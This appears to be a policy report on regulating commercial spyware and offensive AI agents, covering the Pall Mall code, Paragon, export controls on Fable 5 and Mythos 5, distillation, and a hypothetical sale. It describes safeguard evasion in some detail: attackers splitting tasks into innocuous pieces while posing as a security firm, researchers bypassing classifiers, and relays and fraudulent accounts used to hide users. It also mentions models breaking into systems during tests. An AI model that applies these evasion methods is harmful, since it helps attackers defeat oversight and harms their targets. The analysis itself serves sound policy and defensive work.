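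The code applied only to states, and the Paris conference ended without agreement on how to influence companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a later consultation that sought views from companies, researchers and civil society on rules for the industry. The governments completed those rules, now called guidelines, at a third conference on 11 November 2026.

Under British and French guidelines, firms that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools should vet customers, build in technical safeguards and watch for abuse (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Firms should also stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. With a product like Pegasus, ending support would eventually stop new infections. The guidelines only ask firms to "consider" remedies for victims.

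Firms that ignore the guidelines face no penalties. The governments that buy the tools and license their export are supposed to press them to comply. The French foreign ministry insisted that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", arguing that a government gives its word in front of its peers, its industry and its citizens.

Only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, among them Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, although representatives of 43 countries attended. At least 13 of the 27 governments that backed the code for states did not endorse the guidelines. Martin could not establish why. One possible reason is distrust of the organisers, Britain and France. Some participants had complained earlier that the two countries wanted to restrict other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

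The firms that most need the guidelines have also been absent. The 2024 launch drew large technology and security companies, but not the controversial vendors whose products researchers had linked to abuse. Starks (2026) reported in *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* that Apple had sent spyware warnings to people in 99 countries less than two weeks before the final talks. Spyware's targets are therefore widely spread, but the count doesn't measure how many governments were spying, since one customer can attack phones in several countries.

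### Paragon and Italy

Paragon is a good test of these promises because it sold to democracies that had made them. Its founders include Ehud Barak, a former prime minister of Israel, and Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. Its product, Graphite, can break into a phone and read encrypted messages without the target clicking anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*, the American investment firm AE Industrial Partners reportedly bought Paragon for $500 million in December 2024 and planned to merge it with REDLattice, a US company the firm already controlled.

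Early in 2025, WhatsApp found that Paragon's customers had used its Graphite spyware to target about 90 WhatsApp users in various countries. Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors confirmed that Italian journalists and activists were among the targets, according to KETR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Italy signed the code that April, as the scandal unfolded.

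In June, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies. It said this was because the Italian authorities had declined its help in finding out whether someone had used Graphite against a journalist. If that account is accurate, Paragon wanted an inquiry that its customer, a signatory of the code, refused. Italy did hold a parliamentary inquiry, which found the targeting of three activists lawful. Paragon also had commercial reasons to look strict, because it had an American owner and a suspended American contract.

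The Italian case shows that a vendor can enforce a standard against a government. But Paragon acted only after WhatsApp had exposed the targeting, and the journalists did not learn from its departure who had spied on them. Nothing in the public record suggests that the code influenced either side.

### The American immigration contract

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch on 27 September 2024. The procurement notice described a "fully configured proprietary solution" with a licence, hardware, maintenance and training, but did not name Graphite. On 8 October, the Biden administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the 2023 order.

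The pause lasted almost 11 months. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers military and intelligence contracts, first reported that ICE had lifted it at the end of August 2025. By then Paragon had an American owner and the United States had a new president. The country had also signed the Pall Mall code four months earlier, committing it to assess its vendors' respect for human rights. The government has not published such an assessment of Paragon.

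ICE has not explained how it reconciled the contract with the order. Access Now cautions that the restart does not show that anyone had completed the review. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, thinks the American purchase gave ICE a way around the order, which he describes as banning spyware that a foreign government or person controls. The purchase may well have made approval easier. But the order also covers the risk that foreign governments might misuse the product. The Italian case had made that risk harder to dismiss, and a new owner does not remove it if Paragon keeps foreign customers.

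ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said in May that the agency had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. The department would not say whether agents could still use Paragon's tools through a third party. Michigan Public notes that another contractor might bundle those tools with other services, which would make them harder to trace in procurement records.

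Meanwhile, ICE had confirmed that it used spyware. In a letter of 1 April, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that he had approved a tool, which he did not name, for Homeland Security Investigations, an ICE division, to use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers (ICE, 2026). He wrote that he had certified that using it posed no significant security risks or risks of improper use by foreigners. He was repeating the order's test, and he did not explain how the tool met it.

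The certification and the Paragon contract may concern different products, though they are often discussed together. The letter came more than two months after the contract closed, and it doesn't give the date of the certification. Rep. Summer Lee, one of the lawmakers who had asked for records, complained that the department had provided none of the legal analyses, policies or information on targets they wanted.

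The 2023 order still appears to be in force. ICE relied on it in April 2026, and nothing public shows that President Trump has revoked it. In July, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published a letter seeking ICE's analyses of compliance with the order and any reports the agency had sent to the president's national security adviser under it.

On this record, the order had a limited effect. It gave officials grounds to halt a purchase within two weeks and later required the head of an agency to sign a certification. It did not require ICE to give its reasons publicly, and it did not stop the contract from resuming under a new administration. Steven Feldstein, who had argued in 2023 for pressing individual vendors, told NPR that US restraint on spyware was starting to erode. NSO seems to expect more business as a result. In a court filing, it called future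 use of Pegasus by American police or intelligence agencies "reasonably foreseeable".

### Governments start buying offensive AI

Governments now also buy from firms that build offensive tools around AI. Twenty, an American start-up, has contracts worth up to $12.6 million with US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations. In June 2026, investors valued the firm at $1 billion, about 79 times the maximum value of those contracts, so they probably expected much larger sales.

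The 2023 order covers commercial spyware, so it is unclear whether it would restrict a tool designed to disrupt a network rather than collect data from phones. The Pall Mall code covers a much wider range of products and services. Its signatories, including the United States, acknowledged that AI was likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor and regulate. In principle, they should therefore assess an AI vendor's respect for human rights as they would a spyware vendor's. AI was a key topic at the November 2026 conference, but public accounts of the conference include no specific rule for buying offensive AI.

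### The August 2026 memorandum

The US government is also preparing to have companies carry out intrusions on its behalf. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, creates a programme under the Justice and Homeland Security departments. To gather information, participating companies may break into foreign computer systems without the owners' permission. They may also manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and any physical infrastructure those systems control.

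Possible targets include any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or US interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that a foreign intelligence service protects or sometimes employs could therefore be a target, and the foreign government might treat an attack on the gang as an attack on itself.

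Companies can also help choose targets. They may make commercial agreements with other firms and with state and local agencies, receive information about threats, and propose operations in response. For example, a bank that lost money to a fraud ring could give its evidence to a participating company, which could then ask the government to approve an attack on the ring.

The memorandum sets real limits on what a company can do next:

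- Two directors, one from each department, must coordinate on every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- They may not approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
- A company that finds it has hit an American person or a computer in the United States by mistake must stop and report it.
- Activity directed at an American needs any authorisation that the law requires, including a court's where necessary.
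- The government must evaluate each company at least once a year.

The memorandum requires the government's "complete oversight and control", so on paper the programme is not the independent hacking by contractors that Shires opposes. It is harder to judge how closely officials will supervise in practice, because a classified annex governs the approval procedure and the rules for selecting targets. The memorandum does not mention AI, and written approval in advance may be a weak control over an AI agent that chooses its methods during an operation, unless officials approve the range of permitted actions as well as the target.

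It does not mention the 2023 order or the Pall Mall code either. The minimum standards for companies include technical skill, secure premises, vetted staff and proven performance in cyber operations. Officials may add other factors, but respect for human rights, which governments are meant to assess under the code, is not listed. The programme's first status report is due in February 2027 and will go to two White House officials, with no requirement to publish it.

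The directors had until 11 October to write operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that four days after that deadline, the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. The protections probably include legal ones, since hacking abroad for the US government may still break the law in the country where the target's computers are.

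### Empty promises or grounds for refusal?

Arguably, the voluntary codes are empty because the buyers write them, and parts of the Pall Mall texts support this view. The governments used their firmest language for principles they could claim to follow already, and their weakest for excluding vendors. They made themselves responsible, as customers and licensers, for enforcing the industry guidelines, but created no system for checking whether they do. Italy signed while its own use of Graphite was under investigation, and the United States revived a spyware contract months after signing. Neither government had to explain its actions to any other signatory.

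A more favourable reading is that a code gives people a standard to cite in later purchasing decisions. Just Security's *One Step Forward?* welcomed the code as concrete action towards regulation. A procurement officer can now cite a text the government has accepted when rejecting a vendor, and a legislator or journalist can cite it when asking why the government bought from that vendor. The wording can also become stronger. Pytlak told Starks that negotiations on the industry guidelines had moved from a focus on national security and proliferation towards a better balance with human rights.

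The American experience gives the second reading some support, because officials used the 2023 order to pause the Paragon contract and lawmakers later used it to demand records. But the order is binding on agencies, so this is evidence for mandatory rules, not voluntary promises. No government has publicly refused or ended a purchase of an intrusion tool because of the Pall Mall code. This doesn't prove that the code has had no effect, since agencies rarely announce the vendors they turn down and 20 months is a short time in government procurement.

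On present evidence, voluntary codes have done little to restrain governments as buyers, but they may still be useful as drafts of binding conditions. For example, if a government wrote a code's test for vendors into its procurement law, a competitor or an auditor might be able to challenge a purchase from a vendor that failed it.

The most convincing evidence that the codes hold would be a signatory refusing a product it wanted. Dropping a vendor after a scandal, or after finding a better supplier, would show much less. Governments could publish how many vendors they had assessed, how many they had rejected and why, without naming the agencies or revealing what the tools can do. Researchers could then compare signatories with similar non-signatories over several years to see whether only the signatories stopped buying from firms with documented abuses.

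The American programme could be an early test for offensive AI. If officials reject a technically capable company because of its previous customers, and say so in the report due in February 2027, that would be evidence that a standard can restrain a buyer. Outsiders would learn of it only if the White House released the report.

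## Do the same pressure points exist for AI agents?

Pressure on spyware vendors has worked best where they depended on others. Vendors need scarce exploits and experts, some need foreign technology or loans, and all have to keep their product working after a sale. Officials can identify most of the vendors' customers if they try, and companies whose services the vendors abuse can sue them. A firm that sells offensive AI agents may not depend on others in the same ways.

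### Scarce exploits and experts

Only a handful of vendors have the talent to keep finding ways into up-to-date iPhones. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that AI is weakening this limit. A moderately skilled vendor could produce more exploits, and a newcomer would need less money to start. Sanctions would also hurt less, because a vendor with lower costs can lose more customers and stay in business. Some governments might stop buying spyware and build their own, so controls on sellers would no longer affect them.

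The article responds to a case that Google had described a week earlier. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several well-known criminal groups were planning to attack many victims at once with a zero-day exploit. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, though an attacker still needed a valid username and password. The Atlantic Council wrongly places the flaw in Google's own products. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

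Google inferred from the code that the criminals had used AI, though it did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. The program was laid out as tidily as a textbook example, had far more explanatory notes than a criminal would need, and gave the flaw a severity score that no one had assigned. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are good at finding. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the security check, and noticing it required understanding the purpose of the code. Automated testing tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and known dangerous patterns.

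This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have noticed the contradiction and asked a model for the code. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the program.

Operators are scarce too, but *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model doing most of their work in a 2025 campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number. They posed as a security firm and gave Anthropic's coding agent the job in small pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The agent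 also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

The attackers still needed experts to build the scaffolding and check the results, but a few experts could now run intrusions that once took a team. The Coruna and DarkSword iPhone kits are evidence of resale or theft. Nobody has shown that AI helped either kit to spread, so the Atlantic Council is wrong to cite them as evidence that automation is spreading such tools to new users.

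If exploits and experts become less scarce, the best models become the scarce component, and few companies make them. Anthropic has used that position to limit access. In April 2026, it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their own software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

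*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that on 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. It released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and put Fable 5, which has more safeguards, on general sale. Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block what look like requests for help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

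Officials usually blacklist a spyware vendor after its product has reached abusive buyers. By contrast, the maker of the AI model Mythos chose its first users and gave defenders a head start. That head start will last only until a less careful company builds an equally capable model.

### Suppliers within reach of a government

An AI service needs computing power as well as a model, and American rules on advanced chips already take into account who owns the buyer. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in another country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The department has found it much harder to control the models.

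In January 2025, under President Biden, the US government added certain models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, to its export control list, but it never enforced the entry. It made a more forceful attempt on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence to export either model or to let any foreign person use it, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, though not permanent residents. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

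The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but other researchers could repeat the test.

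According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security guessed, before the letter's text was public, that the department had relied on its powers over weapons of mass destruction.

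Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it cites other powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

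The second ground fits the scope of Lutnick's letter badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while his order covered a Canadian lawyer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. House members also had doubts, and in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) they asked the department to list every authority it had relied on.

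Both grounds also require an export, and it is doubtful that using a hosted model involves one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the foreigner receives no code or controlled technology. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that it lacks that power now, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

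For foreigners inside the United States, the department relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as sending it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a big stretch to apply this rule to Fable 5, because a user sees only the answer to a prompt, not the model's code or weights.

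The department could reply that giving customers access amounts to handing over the technology, because a customer with enough answers can train a rival model on them, a practice known as distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, a similar argument already fails under the regulations. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Distillation is also a better reason to control customers who send millions of prompts than to cut off every foreign user.

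The directive ended before any court settled the matter. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to partners the government had approved. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models.

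The letter worked faster than anything the United States has done to a spyware vendor. NSO was still supplying Pegasus more than four years after its listing, whereas Anthropic cut off all its customers within hours. But such an order is hard to sustain because it also disables the product for defenders and ordinary customers. The threat of another order may last longer than the order did. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before a release, though those tools depend on the company obeying American law.

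### Gaps in the American and Chinese rules

In November the department issued a more conventional rule, on computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must also find out who owns the data centres' customers. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

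Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. The rule also deletes the unenforced entry for AI model weights from the export control list. The United States therefore has a standing rule for the chips behind a large rented computing service, but none written for access to a hosted model.

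China, a major source of open-weight models, is drafting controls with a similar gap. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

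Such a rule could stop a Chinese firm from installing a restricted model at a foreign ministry, which is the kind of sale most similar to a spyware sale. It would not stop a foreign customer from using the same model over the internet or downloading one that its maker has already published.

### Customers behind accounts and subsidiaries

A firm that sells attacks to governments, such as the American start-up Twenty, may have customers as easy to identify as NSO's. The customers of the company whose model it uses are harder to identify. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and few of them have signed a contract that an official could inspect.

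On 10 June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had been copying Claude by distillation. The operators made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might make. If the operators spread the work evenly, no single account would have stood out. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the allegation.

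Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three other Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that American export controls do not cover large-scale distillation, so Anthropic has asked the government for help. It has a commercial reason to do so, since distillation lets rivals catch up cheaply. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba ended four days before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, so it can't have copied either model. But the episode is relevant to intrusions even if nobody involved wanted to hack anything, because a provider can lose track, on a very large scale, of who is using its model, and it cannot control a copied model.

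Hackers disguise their accounts in much the same way. Google describes one China-linked group that tried to use a public script to open premium accounts automatically, get past bot checks, and cancel the accounts immediately. Blocking one account achieves little when a script can open another. Another group combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. A relay can mix many people's requests, so the provider can't identify individual users or a clear pattern of work. Google thinks providers can recognise some relays from the servers they run on.

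Some customers can buy AI services without hiding who they are. Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent bought them from OpenAI and Google, the Atlantic Council reports, citing the Financial Times. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with likely military ties, but the sales were lawful because the list restricts only what the Pentagon buys.

There is no common rule, so each provider has written its own, and a company that one provider turns away can try another. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but prohibits distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong, but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. In June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic also limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly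 acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

### Injured companies that could sue

American AI providers have much the same advantages that helped WhatsApp against NSO, including records on their own servers and money for lawyers. Anthropic says the distillers broke its terms of service, and WhatsApp's case rested partly on a similar claim. A provider that sued would still have to link false accounts to a company abroad, and might have to reveal how it detects them. WhatsApp lost its contempt motion because it would not reveal its detection methods.

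A company attacked by an AI agent is in a weaker position than WhatsApp, which could trace the attack to NSO. The company may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Even Google, which has one of the best threat research teams and access to Gemini's records, could only say that an AI model had probably helped with the criminals' zero-day and that it did not think the model was Gemini. The proof is usually in the model provider's logs, and the provider may not want to hand them over if they show that its safeguards failed.

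Even with the logs, the victim would have to choose whom to sue. The court found NSO liable because it had built the means of access to WhatsApp's servers and worked around each of WhatsApp's fixes. A firm that runs an offensive agent for its clients does something very similar, unlike a general-purpose AI provider that a criminal has deceived, especially if that provider spent money trying to prevent the misuse.

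The copyright claim that Fortra and Microsoft used against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike doesn't work well for open-weight models either, because their makers let anyone copy them. If a licence forbids criminal use, the maker could choose to sue those who break it.

### The seller's role after the sale

An attacker who relies on a hosted model depends on its provider even more than a Pegasus customer depends on NSO, because each step of the attack needs a new response from the provider's servers. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. For Fable 5, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, although it says customers dislike this.

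PromptSpy, a malicious program for Android phones, illustrates both attackers' dependence on AI providers and a way to reduce it. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, which returns the place to tap or swipe next. Google disabled the assets associated with the program, but its designers had expected such a response, and PromptSpy can receive new access keys for the model while running on a victim's phone. Attackers can get keys by opening accounts or by stealing them, and anyone who uses a stolen key appears to the provider as a paying customer. In March 2026, a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects companies to several AI providers. Google warned that this could have exposed many victims' keys.

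An open-weight model removes the dependence altogether. Unlike an exploit, it can also remain useful after someone fixes the flaw it found, because it can look for another. It will probably find fewer as defenders use newer models to fix their software.

### Models that anyone can run

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers had paired automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Either way, they largely avoid the provider's checks on customers, but the provider can cut off only the resold access. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented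 nearly all of them.

Scaffolding is also easy to get. Google saw a suspected China-linked group use two ready-made agent programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike chose between scanning tools by itself and kept track of possible ways in, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

The maker of an open-weight model has one good opportunity to limit misuse, before it publishes the files. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth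 of the improvement. The ability probably comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product.

Moonshot made the files public on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led the open-weight field on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now train it further, including on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The rise in attacks that Britain observed began about two months before the release, when attackers were already managing with weaker models, so this model can't have started it.

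### Easier and harder than spyware

The answer at each point depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Pressure point | If the seller uses a hosted model | If the seller uses an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce exploits and experts | About as easy. The seller needs fewer of both, but needs access to one of a few leading models. | Harder. The seller needs fewer of both, and the model is free. |
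| Foreign suppliers | Easier for the provider's own government, which can stop access within hours but may stop everyone's. | Harder. Only chips and rented computing remain, and a small seller needs little of either. |
| Identifiable customers | Harder for the model's provider, which sees accounts, relays and subsidiaries among millions of ordinary users. | Harder. Only the seller knows who they are. |
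| Companies able to sue | Mixed. The provider's logs can supply proof, but the victim doesn't have them. | Harder. The victim may never learn which model attacked it, and copyright is little help. |
| Role after the sale | Easier. The provider can log each step and end the service. | Harder. The model keeps working without its maker. |

Every pressure point in the table is harder to apply to AI agents because they also have general uses. The order against Fable 5, unlike the blacklisting of NSO, took a working tool away from programmers and network defenders around the world.

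Strict control of hosted models will also send some attackers to open-weight ones, just as customers of a blacklisted vendor may go to another. This matters less when open-weight models are much worse at the task. The British findings suggest they are already good enough for an ordinary break-in at a poorly protected company. Getting into an up-to-date iPhone is far harder. If the best hosted models are even a few months ahead of open-weight ones at this, controlling them could keep the ability from some buyers until Apple has fixed the flaws those models can find.

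## How a sale of an offensive AI agent could be controlled

Where the model runs affects every step of a sale. The following example, including both companies, is invented to illustrate the differences. Corvane, a start-up in an EU country, builds an agent that uses a general-purpose model to break into phones and email accounts. An American fund buys a third of the company. Corvane sells a two-year service through a reseller called Ostrel to a police agency outside the EU, which says it will use the agent against drug traffickers. The police use it on a journalist. A year later, an engineer leaves Corvane with a copy of the software.

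Most of the controls that could apply are still proposals. The Atlantic Council worked out rules for brokers and resellers in its study of intermediaries and later extended some of them to AI. In August 2026 Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposed eight safeguards for American companies that use AI to hack foreign criminals for the US government, under that month's presidential memorandum:

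1. Test each AI system in realistic simulated networks before anyone uses it.
2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and give congressional committees the reasons.
3. Monitor the system in real time.
4. Build in ways for trained operators to intervene, restrict the system or shut it down.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter.
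6. Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Set stronger penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly.
8. Require fuller reports to Congress, and as far as possible to the public, when an operation exceeds its limits.

That programme does not cover a sale to a foreign police force. Corvane's own government could still require most of the safeguards as conditions of an export licence, with its parliament taking the role of Congress.

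### If the model stays with an American provider

Corvane first has to get a model to help with intrusions. Models on general sale have safeguards that block much of this work, so an honest applicant would ask the provider for special access. The provider could then ask who owns Corvane, what the agent does and who will buy it, and would keep the answers and a record of the agent's requests. Corvane could pass the check by posing as a penetration-testing firm, and it might do enough real testing to look convincing. It could also open an ordinary account and split the work into pieces that look harmless, as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did.

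Stricter checks would burden honest security testers most, especially those who work alone, because they would have to show that each client had agreed to a test. Safeguards can also delay defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its response team tried to use an AI laboratory's model against the intruder, but the model's safeguards hampered the work, Fortune (2026) reports. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Providers could reduce such delays by approving defenders in advance, so that they don't have to prove who they are during an attack.

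The American fund's purchase would come under the Atlantic Council's proposal to extend the US Treasury's screening of investment abroad to offensive AI. The best evidence would be the fund's own study of Corvane's business, and a good company register would show the new shareholder. The screening could fail if the fund invested through a holding company in a country with a secretive register, or bought its stake while Corvane still described itself as a testing firm. A rule that covered only investment in adversaries such as China would also miss Corvane, as it would miss the many spyware vendors based in friendly countries. The Atlantic Council also notes that the United States has no national company register, only a separate one for each state.

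The next possible control is an export licence from Corvane's government, if the sale needs one. The agent stays on Corvane's servers and the police log in from abroad, and governments disagree on whether that counts as an export. If it does, officials would have Corvane's application to review and could also require test results and a certificate of fitness. Corvane might avoid a review of the risk of internal repression by naming Ostrel as the buyer, because EU governments need not weigh that risk when they license a sale to a private company.

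The certificate could quickly go out of date, because officials would be certifying a particular combination of model, scaffolding and tools, and any of these can change the following week. Corvane might deliberately change the scaffolding after the test, or the provider might replace the model with a newer version for ordinary commercial reasons. A licence could require a new test after every major change, but that would be expensive for a product that improves every few months.

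Ostrel would be the main target of Know Your Vendor rules. The Atlantic Council's detailed American version would apply to brokers and resellers that bid for government cyber operations contracts. A US defence purchasing directive already covers the name and location of every intermediary, and the new rules would add investors and parent companies. But Ostrel sells to foreign police and never bids in Washington or London, so it would have nothing to disclose there unless the licensing office asked the same questions.

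The Atlantic Council also proposes certificates for brokers and resellers with a record of accurate disclosure, human rights assessments and cooperation with official inquiries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would issue and revoke the certificates, the State Department would supply human rights assessments, and the Treasury would check for sanctions. Britain would divide the work among its export licensing, foreign policy and sanctions offices. Certified firms would get faster licences for low-risk deals and a better chance of winning government contracts.

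These rewards would mean little to Ostrel, and certification would be voluntary. Sarah Graham, who co-wrote the study, says in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) that the prospect of high profits can overshadow non-binding advice on checking customers. A government could make the certificate compulsory by refusing to license any sale through an uncertified reseller. That would work well against newly registered shell companies, which have no record to show, but it would also shut out honest newcomers. Corvane could respond by selling to a certified firm that then quietly resold the service to Ostrel. Only contracts and payment records held by the companies themselves would reveal the resale.

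#### Who checks the police?

Before the sale, Corvane could check whether the police agency needs a judge's approval to hack a phone and whether it has spied on journalists before. The contract could limit the agent's use to named crimes and to phones in one country. Once the service starts, someone has to check whether the police keep to these limits, but Corvane's government has no right to inspect a foreign police headquarters.

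An independent auditor could check how a police agency uses an offensive AI agent. AI companies have begun to accept outside investigation of their own failures. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records for an initial eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. A police agency would be unlikely to allow such access during a live investigation, but it might let an auditor examine a random sample of closed cases and match each target to a court order. Police who wanted to spy on a journalist could still avoid detection by listing her as a suspect in a drugs case, unless the auditor could also read the evidence against her.

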